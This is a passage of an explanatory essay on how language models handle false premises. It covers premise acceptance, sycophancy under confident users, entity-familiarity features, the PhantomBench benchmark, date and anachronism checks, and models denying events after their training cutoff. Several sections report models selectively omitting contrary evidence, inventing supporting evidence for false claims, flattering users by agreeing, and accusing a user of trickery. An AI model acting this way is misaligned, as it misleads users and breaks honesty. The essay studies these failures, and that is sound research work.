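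GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, rejected the premise in 84% of its replies and accepted it in 10%. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rejected it in 16% and accepted it in 50%. Mistral 7B rejected it in 2% and accepted it in 92%. All three date from 2024 and lag far behind current models, so the differences between types of question are now more informative than the overall rates.

The most consistent influence was how likely the scene was. Some questions described ordinary conference activities, such as giving a speech, and others described unlikely ones, such as karaoke or a magic show. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the unlikely premises but only 74% of the likely ones. For Llama the figures were 20% and 11%. Likelihood had the same effect with the dog and the penguin, but people would presumably not have accepted so many of the magic shows. Sieker and colleagues did not test people on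 their questions, and they note that no comprehensive study of human replies to false presuppositions exists.

Wording had less regular effects. Llama rejected 21% of the premises in plain questions, 16% in negated ones, and 9% in those containing a word such as "possibly". GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. The type of trigger affected both models somewhat, but not systematically. Llama did worst with small particles and GPT-4o with possessives.

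GPT-4o also rejected fewer false premises when the question paired parties with similar politics. It rejected 70% of premises that put a politician from the centre-left SPD at a Die Linke conference or the reverse, but 91% when the parties were Die Linke and the AfD. This looks like the effect of similar names in the Moses illusion. However, GPT-4o rejected 92% when the parties were the centre-right CDU and the AfD, which are closer to each other than Die Linke and the AfD. The mention of the AfD, rather than the political distance between the parties, may have raised the rejection rate.

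The rejection rates are hard to interpret for two reasons. Every question had a false premise, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Politicians also sometimes speak at other parties' events, which makes the likelier premises hard to rule out from memory. A model that accepted one might have lacked the knowledge to reject it, though this is much less likely for (a).

### The effect of a user's confidence

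*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, by Rose Sathyanathan, Kinshuk Vasisht and Danish Pruthi, measured what happens when the claim stays the same and the user sounds surer of it. They collected about 13,000 claims, some true and some false, from datasets on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appeared in five queries. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the levels were as follows:

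- Level 0 asks whether the claim is true.
- Level 1 mentions having heard it and asks for more information.
- Level 2 calls it widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- Level 3 cites credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it.
- Level 4 demands a comprehensive report confirming it.

Another model labeled each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or staying neutral. Its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400 replies.

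Reasoning before replying raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but models that reasoned still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model, with reasoning on, contradicted at three of the levels.

| Model | Level 0: asks if the claim is true | Level 2: calls it widely accepted | Level 4: demands a report |
|---|---|---|---|
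| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 63.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0 | 69.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 67.9 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 74.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 76.4 | 58.8 |

Presupposition doesn't explain all of these failures. At level 0, the user asks whether a claim is true without assuming that it is, yet the models failed to contradict 15% to 21% of the false claims. The models may have lacked the relevant fact or had it wrong.

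The fall from level 0 to level 2, between 8 and 15 points, is the best measure of the effect of confidence, because after level 2 the user also stops asking for information and asks for writing that supports the claim. Between levels 2 and 4, GPT-OSS 20B lost another 34 points and GPT-5 Mini only 3. A model that writes such a piece might believe the claim or might be following an instruction to argue one side, and the scores don't distinguish these cases.

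As the user became surer, the models also agreed more often with true claims. Between levels 0 and 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.8 points on true claims and lost 7.6 on false ones, while GPT-OSS 20B gained 14.1 and lost 15.4. In all six models, the gain and the loss were within three points of each other. So a confident user mainly made the models readier to agree and had little effect on how well they told true claims from false ones. The capital letters in the Moses experiments had a similar effect in the opposite direction, making people readier to object. At level 4, the gain and the loss were no longer close, and every model lost more on false claims than it gained on true ones.

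Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, together with the reasoning that led to them. In 57% of cases, the models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning. In most of those cases, they then made small factual errors while assembling support for the claim and carried the errors through to a confident conclusion. In 43% of cases, the models presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or report.

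The uncertainty resembles the lower confidence of people who fall for the Moses illusion, in that both people and models answer despite some sign of the problem. The comparison is loose because a person's confidence rating and a model's written doubts are different kinds of evidence. Beucler and colleagues' participants reported their lower confidence, whereas a user who reads only a model's final reply may see none of its doubts.

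### Conversational habit or a reward for agreeing

There are two main explanations for why models go along with premises they could have rejected. First, they may have learned the habit from text written by people, who go along with most presuppositions in conversation. Second, later training may reward agreement. Developers often ask people to compare replies, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

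The effect of plausibility fits the habit explanation better than the reward explanation. A user who asks about a speech at a party conference doesn't obviously want agreement more than one who asks about a magic show, so a reward for agreeing doesn't clearly explain why GPT-4o treats them differently. But ordinary factual knowledge could also produce the difference, because the training text makes some events look much less likely than others. If the models have learned a human habit, they have learned it imperfectly, since Llama and Mistral accepted premises that almost any listener would question.

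The effect of confidence fits the reward explanation better. Sathyanathan and colleagues also favour this explanation. They suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training to produce a single definite answer makes this worse. The omission of contrary evidence fits it too, because a model that leaves out evidence it has already found is doing more than overlooking a premise. But in half of the replies they read, those from levels 3 and 4, the user had explicitly asked for a supporting article. Habit could also explain part of the confidence effect, because in ordinary text a request for evidence of something "widely accepted" is usually followed by that evidence.

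The two explanations lead to different predictions about (a). The user names the Security Council but expresses no opinion about it, so the model has little to agree with. If the model still invents a decision, habit is the more likely cause. If the user instead wrote "Everyone knows the Security Council condemned Japan in 1931, so write an article about it", both habit and the tendency to agree could affect the response.

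A direct test would be to ask a model the same questions before and after training on people's preferences. If it accepted false premises equally often both times, the reward could not be the main cause, but if acceptance rose sharply after the training, habit alone could not explain it. Neither Sieker and colleagues nor Sathyanathan and colleagues made this comparison. Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, which doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences.

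Such a test would be awkward to run because a model without the later training doesn't reliably respond to a question with an answer. It may continue (a) with more exam questions. Researchers would have to put the question inside a written dialogue, which could itself affect the result. If the dialogue showed an expert correcting people's mistakes, the model would be more likely to challenge the premise, even before any training that rewarded agreement.

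## Checking whether the thing named exists

The Ostend Lighthouse Tribunal is invented, but the International Commission of the Cape Spartel Light was real and maintained a lighthouse in Morocco under a treaty of 1865. The names alone don't show which one existed. If a model's training text contained nothing about a name, either no such thing exists or few people wrote about it. A model that answers anyway will invent rulings for the tribunal, while one that treats every unfamiliar name as fake will tell users that the Cape Spartel commission never existed.

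### How a model registers a familiar name

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which successive layers update. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that show whether a model can recall facts about a name. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a much larger set. A feature often corresponds to an idea a person can recognise.

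The researchers first had Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four types. One of these features was active on the real titles *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

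Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect replies by artificially increasing them. Increasing the unknown-name feature made the smaller chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also reduced the attention that later parts of the model gave to the name, which they normally use to retrieve facts about it. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but increasing the known-name feature made the model invent an answer.

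Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" is active unless something suppresses it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known entities suppress the circuit and the model answers. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features, so the model declines. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

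The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact that the user wants. Recognising the name suppresses the default, so the model gives the most plausible guess. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it answered that it could not name a paper with confidence.

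"Ostend", "lighthouse" and "tribunal" are all familiar words. If that familiarity carries over to the whole name, a model could invent a ruling in the same way.

### Familiar names and real names

These features track whether a name is familiar to the model, which is only loosely related to whether the thing named exists. Ferrando and colleagues labelled names by whether the model could recall facts about them, so an obscure real film counted as unknown. Their unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended.

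*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared familiarity and existence directly, using four sizes of the Polish model Bielik. One part of the test asked who each of 126 athletes was: 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented. Brzezinka measured how concentrated the model's activity was before it wrote anything. Results are in AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measure separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at 0.97 to 1.00, but obscure real athletes from invented ones at only 0.70 to 0.82. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, raised the second range to 0.82–0.91. Even these lower scores may partly reflect differences in how made-up names look, so they are an upper limit on how well the signal identifies real people.

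Bielik almost never acted on the signal. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about the athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people. Only two were refusals and one was hedged.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in a small Gemma 2 chat model. A probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from 50 about real ones. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of 100 questions about invented things. The model's activations also separated common real names from obscure ones almost perfectly, so the probe's perfect score doesn't show that the model can detect non-existence.

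### From the signal to the reply

Part of the explanation may be that detecting an unfamiliar name and declining to answer are largely separate processes. Galeone and colleagues compared two directions in the model's activations, one that distinguished fake names from real ones and one that produced a refusal. The directions were about 83 degrees apart, close to a right angle. Strengthening one version of the fake-name direction even made the model refuse less often.

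Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how the push to answer and the push to abstain compete. For each question, they subtracted the score of the most likely first token of an abstention from that of the most likely first token of an answer, so a positive result means the model leans toward answering. Across ten open models, the result was positive on 27% of unanswerable questions. The components that favoured answering mostly acted in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Multiplying the output of the abstaining components by up to 1,000 didn't eliminate wrongful answers.

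This differs from Anthropic's account, in which the model declines by default. The two teams studied different models, and Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer or with missing documents rather than invented names, so their result may not apply to the Ostend tribunal.

Models may not normally rely much on the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced the finding that strongly increasing the unknown-name feature makes models abstain more. Abstention on questions about unknown names rose from 33% to 79%. But that increase takes the feature far beyond the values it has on ordinary text. Setting it near the top of its normal range, only at the end of the name, raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Copying its values from questions about unknown names into matching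 questions about known ones reproduced only 12% of the usual difference in abstention, which is also not clearly different from zero.

A broader pattern did better in Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. Copying the average difference between activations on known and unknown names reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention. Removing it eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. Models clearly represent familiarity, but no single feature determines whether they answer or decline.

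### How PhantomBench invents things

Anyone can ask a model about something that doesn't exist and read the reply, without the access to its internals that experiments on activations require. Jung and Gonen (2026) did this in *PHANTOMBENCH*, a benchmark of 62,411 invented names, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are entities such as festivals, elections and conferences.

A program built the invented terms from real medical, scientific and legal vocabulary. It joined parts of two words, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with real or blended words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, it combined a common pattern with a more distinctive phrase, such as "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" for a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

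This process can produce real names by accident. Jung and Gonen therefore searched for each of their 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four capitalization patterns. They discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once. They then reduced the remaining 78,572 to the final total by limiting how often the same entity pattern could recur.

Two people rated a sample of the names. The invented terms seemed about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. The invented entities were about as plausible but less specific, so some may read more like descriptions than names.

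Each name is used in several questions. Some ask directly whether the thing exists, while others ask what it means or refers to, or when and where it originated or happened. For some terms, other questions cover the word's origin, uses and related concepts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies whether each reply abstains. Asking for context and suggesting that the user meant something else both count as abstaining. A reply fails if it treats the thing as real without enough warning. In a check on 120 replies, Gemini's classifications agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

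### Direct and presupposing questions

The table shows the percentage of failures for seven of the 23 models, on a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
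| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 37 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 6% of direct questions about existence and 42% of questions about meaning. For invented entities, the figures were 9% and 31%. Both kinds of question used the same names, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. Asking about the meaning takes the thing's existence for granted, and models, like people, often accept such a premise. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the newest Gemini model tested, but it failed more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash on every type of question that took existence for granted.

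Presupposition explains only part of the failures, because questions about dates and places also presuppose that the thing exists. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on them less often than on questions about meaning, and Llama 3.1 8B failed on them less often even than on direct questions. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place has to be specific, whereas a question about meaning allows many plausible answers. A model can also construct a meaning for "entermolecule chemistry" from its parts. The judge counts the reply as an abstention if the model presents that meaning as a guess, and as a failure if it presents it as a definition.

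A model can simply answer "no" to "Was there an Ostend Lighthouse Tribunal?", but the expected answer to "What did the Ostend Lighthouse Tribunal decide in 1908?" is a ruling. The model has plenty of material for one, since Ostend is a Belgian port, lighthouses are expensive to run, and governments of the period took disputes to arbitration. A ruling that divided the cost of a lighthouse between Belgium and Britain would sound reasonable.

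A system could therefore extract the premise that the tribunal existed, check it with a separate question and use the answer when writing the reply. The figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash suggest that this would catch many invented things, although Jung and Gonen didn't test the procedure. It would be less useful for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about dates. It could also do harm if the model wrongly answered "no" when asked whether the Cape Spartel commission existed.

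### Larger and more specialised models

Larger models are not reliably better at checking whether a named thing exists. In the Qwen 3 family, the failure rate on questions about what a term means fell from 23% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 8% in the 14-billion one, then rose to 14% in the 32-billion one. On questions about where an invented entity was located or took place, the 32-billion model failed 43% of the time, more than the smallest model. Llama's failure rate on the meaning of terms rose more sharply, from 26% in the 8-billion model to 51% in the 70-billion one, but the two models came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

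Larger models may treat more invented names as partly familiar because they have learned more of the words and patterns in those names. Jung and Gonen found some evidence for the general idea. Across seven open models, failures were more common for invented names that looked more plausible or more closely resembled a real name. But the correlations were only about 0.2, and they didn't test whether this explains the effect of model size.

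Specialist training didn't consistently help. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, failed on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model on those questions, and the legal model SaulLM failed on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral.

### Caution about real things

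As with Sieker and colleagues' questions, a model that always objected would get a perfect score on the invented names. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked models the same kinds of question about real concepts, both common (appearing at least 500 times in Dolma) and rare (appearing no more than 15 times). Most models abstained much more often on invented names than on common concepts. But the models that did best on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common concepts, so some of their success came from general caution.

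The rare concepts are a closer match for the Cape Spartel commission. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The rates for invented names correlated at 0.777 with those for rare names and at 0.306 with those for common names. Models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names, such as by pleading ignorance or suggesting a typing error.

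For Jung and Gonen, this makes invented names a convenient way to study how models handle rare knowledge. It is a problem for an existence check, though, because the high correlation suggests that making a model more cautious about invented names will also make it more cautious about obscure real ones, even if the two rates aren't equal. Brzezinka's measurements support this, since obscure and invented athletes looked much more alike inside the model than famous and obscure athletes did.

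*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about real entities, shows that cautious models can leave many questions about real things unanswered. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. But a model that declines more doesn't always give fewer correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama gave false answers to 30.0% and Gemma to 58.7%. Llama declined most of the rest, while Gemma rarely declined.

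Abstentions can also contain made-up claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had counted as abstentions and found false claims in 17% of them. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B correctly said that there was no well-documented event of that name. It then described a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane, so the user may still come away with a false belief.

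### What web search adds

Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots that search the web before replying often handle invented names correctly, probably because the search returns no match. A search can also find the Cape Spartel commission when the model has no information about it. Searching can therefore help avoid both accepting invented things and rejecting real ones, whereas general caution reduces the first error but increases the second.

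Search is less reliable for things with little written about them. A rare term may return only a few results, which the model can still misinterpret or embellish. Searches in languages other than English may find less. Some hospitals and security agencies can't let a model search the web, for privacy or safety reasons.

A search for the Ostend tribunal could return pages about Ostend's lighthouse or about other tribunals, and the model has to notice that none of them mentions the Ostend tribunal itself. Jung and Gonen found that models sometimes replace an invented name with a similar real one and answer about that without telling the user. Even an exact match shows only that the phrase appears somewhere, possibly in a novel, a hoax or another model's invented answer.

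### Unattested and non-existent

PhantomBench classifies a name as non-existent if it doesn't appear in Dolma. This shows only that the name is *unattested*, meaning nobody used that exact wording in those documents. Dolma ends in 2023, so it can't include names coined later. An exact search also misses variants, so "constantflow element" might not appear even if "constant flow element" does.

Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search to check whether 2,260 of their names existed, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. In a separate check, 156 (6.9%) had a variant in Dolma, although some variants meant something different. Excluding either group changed the failure rates by about a third of a percentage point on average, so the labels are accurate enough for comparing models.

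A search that finds nothing may not justify telling a user that a name is invented. Suppose users ask about 1,000 unfamiliar names, of which 950 are real and 50 are invented. If search finds nothing for 5% of the real names and all of the invented ones, about 48 real names and 50 invented ones will go unmatched. A model that declared every unmatched name non-existent would be wrong almost half the time. If search missed only 1% of the real names, the model would still be wrong about one time in six.

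Failing to find something is much stronger evidence that it doesn't exist when there is a complete list to check. The UN Charter lists the organisation's six principal organs, so a model can safely say that the UN has no principal organ called the Lighthouse Council. No such list covers every tribunal that two governments ever set up, so a failed search for the Ostend tribunal justifies only "I can find no record of it". The Security Council is on the Charter's list, so question (a) names a body that exists.

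## Checking whether it existed at that time and place

Catching the false premise in question (a) requires knowing when the UN Security Council began. Other questions may also require knowing when something ended or where it existed.

### The interval test

Suppose a thing began at time s and ended at time e, so that it existed throughout the interval [s, e]. If it still exists, e is open. A premise that places the thing at time t can be true only if:

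s ≤ t ≤ e

Some premises join two things, as in "What did Mozart say to Queen Victoria?" For the two to have met, both must have been alive at once, so the later starting date can't come after the earlier end date:

max(s₁, s₂) ≤ min(e₁, e₂)

Victoria was born in 1819 and Mozart died in 1791, so the premise is false. If a question names a place, the thing it asks about must also have existed there at the relevant time.

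| Question | Thing | When it existed | Date in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | UN Security Council | 1946 to now | 1931 | Too early |
| (b) | French monarchy | Until 1870, with gaps | Today | Too late |
| (d) | State of Great Britain | 1707 to 1801 | 1700 | Too early |
| (d) | Office of prime minister | 1721 to now, by the usual account | 1700 | Too early |

A checker has to store more than one interval for the French monarchy. France abolished it in 1792 and restored it in 1814. The last king reigned until 1848 and the last emperor until 1870. A checker that stored only the first and last dates would wrongly accept the question "Who was King of France in 1800?"

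Dates also need to be precise enough for the question. Great Britain was formed on 1 May 1707, so a checker that compared only years would wrongly accept a question about its government in March 1707.

The overlap test applies only to relations that require two things to exist at the same time, such as meeting, governing or using. Discussing something doesn't require this, which is why a modern historian can write about ancient Rome. If (a) means a decision at any later date about the 1931 invasion, the Council's starting date doesn't rule it out.

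### Unclear dates, changing names and moving borders

The office in (d) has no agreed starting date, so s could be anything from 1721 to 1905. A checker can store the whole range. The premise is false on any definition because 1700 is before the whole range. If a question is about 1725, which is inside the range, the result depends on the definition.

Great Britain became part of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Ireland in 1801. If the office of Prime Minister is dated from 1905, when the title became official, the overlap test would oddly imply that nobody, not even Walpole, was ever Prime Minister of Great Britain. To avoid challenging valid questions, a model should object to a date only if it is wrong under every reasonable definition.

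Changing an institution's name doesn't change when it began to exist. Ceylon became Sri Lanka in 1972, but "What was the population of Sri Lanka in 1960?" has an ordinary answer because the country already existed. The League of Nations and the United Nations were separate organisations with different founding treaties and members. The League did not dissolve until April 1946, three months after the Security Council first met, so the UN can't be the League under a new name. A reply to (a) can mention the League, but the premise is still false.

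Offices differ between neighbouring countries. Finland has a president, but Sweden has a king. A checker that looked up "president" and "Sweden" separately would accept "Who was President of Sweden in 1990?", because presidents and Sweden both existed then. It has to look up the office of President of Sweden, which has never existed. Borders also move. Strasbourg belonged to Germany from 1871 until the end of the First World War, so no French prefect governed it in 1900, although France, Strasbourg and French prefects all existed then.

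A model should check when the thing itself existed, not when its name was coined, because some names are newer than the things they refer to. Scholars began calling the eastern Roman state the "Byzantine Empire" after it fell in 1453, and its inhabitants had called themselves Romans. The First World War got its number mostly in hindsight. If a user asks who ruled the Byzantine Empire in 1100, the model should answer "Alexios I Komnenos", and objecting to the name would be pedantic. Questions about the name itself are an exception. For example, "Why did most recruits in 1914 call it the First World War?" does have a false premise.

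Even specialists disagree about some anachronisms. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had three experts judge whether passages written by language models could plausibly come from 1914. After practice and discussion, the experts agreed 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.554. The experts often had to do extra research, and they had to judge attitudes as well as facts. Experts should disagree less about when an institution was founded.

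### How well a model can compare dates

A model that knows two dates may still fail to compare them. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tried to separate this failure from missing knowledge. Before each task, they asked the model for the year of each item, such as the start of a presidency, and kept only the items for which it gave the exact year. Any remaining mistakes should then come from reasoning about time.

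In one anachronism task, GPT-4.1 had to label statements "Possible" or "Not possible" without explanation. Each statement paired a US president with an activity, such as travelling by railway or using generative AI while in office. The correct label was "Possible" if the president's term overlapped the period in which the activity was available.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman report accuracy above 90% throughout. In batches of 6 and 20 statements, it was between 98.2% and 99.8%. Their figures for batches of 10, from 90.8% to 95.0%, are identical to those they give for a different task, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

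Because starting dates can be unclear, they dropped any president whose term overlapped a technology's "grey zone", meaning any gap between its invention and its first recorded use by a sitting president. A test designer can leave out such cases, but a model still has to reply to a user who asks about one of those years.

Whether some of the reported errors are really errors depends on the dates used. GPT-4.1 accepted that John Quincy Adams, who left office in 1829, could have appeared in a photograph as president. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman count this as a mistake because practical photography dates from 1839, but another of their datasets puts the invention of photography in 1826, during Adams's term. They also mark GPT-4.1 wrong for saying that Ulysses S. Grant could not have used the White House telephone. The model was right by their own dates, since Grant left office in 1877 and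 the White House had no telephone until 1879.

#### Overlapping lives

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also asked whether a historical figure could have exchanged a letter with a given president. For Rutherford B. Hayes and Dwight Eisenhower, GPT-4.1 first answered that they couldn't have met. It then identified an overlap in their lives from 1890 to 1893 and revised its answer, calling a meeting chronologically possible but implausible. Eisenhower was two when Hayes died. Overlapping lifetimes show only that the dates don't rule out contact between two people.

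To remove this ambiguity, they asked whether two, three or four presidents had all been alive at the same time. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy in batches of six questions that all had the same correct answer.

| Presidents in each group | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 95.5% |

As the groups grew, GPT-4.1 became much worse at confirming real overlaps but stayed good at rejecting false ones. With four presidents, it denied more than a third of the real overlaps. In a conversation, it would be wrongly challenging a true premise. One possible reason is that most random groups of four presidents never coexisted, so "no" is a good guess for a model that doesn't work through all eight dates.

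Missing knowledge could also have contributed. The screening covered when each presidency began, but this task depends on when each president was born and died.

Letting a model reason before answering would probably help. When Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked for ten presidents in chronological order, GPT-4.1 got the whole list right only 36% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and GPT-5 at its medium and high reasoning settings, made no mistakes even with all 43 presidents on the list. The researchers ran the anachronism task only on GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models.

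### Judging an anachronism and answering a question that contains one

BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tests for language models, includes a task in which the model decides whether a statement contains an anachronism. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 12 models in *Beyond Confidence*, a study of whether models' ratings of their own answers predict mistakes. They placed it in the easier of their two groups of tasks.

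Question (a) presupposes that the Council could have acted in 1931. Similarly, "Who photographed John Quincy Adams at the White House in 1827?" takes for granted what "Could John Quincy Adams have appeared in a photograph while president?" leaves open. For invented terms, Jung and Gonen found that some models did far worse when a question presupposed that the thing existed than when they were asked whether it did. The same could happen with dates, so a high score on a "possible or not" task doesn't show that a model will challenge the premise of (a).

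Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing this by putting wrong years into questions. For example, "Who did President Bush run against in 2004?" has a false premise if the year is changed to 2001, when there was no presidential election. They changed the years in about 27,000 questions about news events and compared the replies of Alpaca 7B, a small early model, with the original answers. Its score fell by only about 10% when the year was off by three, so it mostly still gave the original answer. The drop was about a third when the year was off by 20.

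Another test used questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for, and varied the year. Alpaca gave the same answer for every year in 21.4% of cases. The figure was 62.5% for text-davinci-003, a much larger model from OpenAI, and 66.9% for RedPajama 7B. For example, RedPajama's answer for Cristiano Ronaldo was Real Madrid whatever the year.

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The altered questions are a rough substitute for (a), because some will still have had true premises, and because Wallat and colleagues measured whether answers matched, not whether the model objected to the date.

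A more direct test would turn each impossible statement from the anachronism task into a question that assumes it. If a model called the statement impossible but answered the question as if the statement were true, that would suggest it can compare the dates but fails to apply the check when answering. Matching questions about possible events would show whether the model also challenged true premises. Neither BIG-bench nor Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman include such pairs.

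### Denying things newer than the training data

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid. Perplexity replied, "The premise of your question is not supported by credible reporting." It added that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

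The only fault in Perplexity's reply is that it rejects a true premise. Like a good challenge to (a), it identifies the premise, calls it false and offers a correction.

In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (2026), the philosopher Brian Earp describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize. It replied that she had not won it but had received the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, and that people often confuse the two. Machado had won both, the Sakharov Prize in 2024 and the Nobel in 2025, so ChatGPT's explanation was plausible but wrong. When Earp pasted in a *New York Times* passage that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong" and recommended a correction.

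Some models have even disputed the current year. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a test by Andrej Karpathy, who used Google's Gemini 3 before its release in November 2025. Without internet access, the model denied that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. It corrected itself once it could look up current information.

#### Where the interval test goes wrong

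A model's training data ends at a *cutoff* some time before the present. If a premise is dated before the cutoff, the model may have the facts needed to check it. If it is dated in the future, the model can say that the time has not come yet. If it is dated between the cutoff and the present, the model can't know from training what happened, so a missing record is no evidence that the premise is false.

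A model that assumes the present date is its training cutoff leaves no gap between the two. It treats events after the cutoff as still in the future, and people who took office after it as mistakes in the question. It may also treat the last state of affairs in its training data as permanent, although the data can show only that something had not ended before the cutoff.

Some evidence suggests that models place the present near their cutoff. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this using verb tense. Given "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", while for a future year it should prefer "is" or "will". They took the model's current year to be the year at which the past tense stops being more likely. In 13 models without instruction training, this year differed from the cutoff by ten months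 on average.

#### What the current date changes

Developers can state the current date in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The date shows how much time has passed since the model's training cutoff, so the model can include in its answer that something may have happened since then.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating the date in a prompt can have a limited effect. They prompted models with a current year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. One small model, trained with such prompts, named the right year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its use of tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the newer models they tested, Qwen 3.5 27B, always named the right year and used the matching tense 53.3% of the time.

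Most of those 351 years fall far outside the gap of a year or two that a model in use normally has to bridge. Van Adrichem and colleagues also didn't test whether a model with an outdated sense of tense is more likely to deny recent events.

Users have reported something similar in Gemini 3. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from early 2026, quotes the model's reasoning when it had both the date and search results. Asked who led the Department of War, the model described news from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". The US War Department disappeared in 1947, and its name returned only in September 2025, as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, so the question would have been anachronistic according to older training data. When asked about the leading language models, Gemini treated recent products such as GPT-5.2 as speculation. Its final answers were still nearly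 always reasonable. It accepted the date as part of a hypothetical scenario, which was enough to answer correctly but took up much of its reasoning.

Models may also fail to mention the gap. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of how well models fact-check Chinese misinformation, models acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average, though Yi-large did so more than 95% of the time.

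#### What search changes

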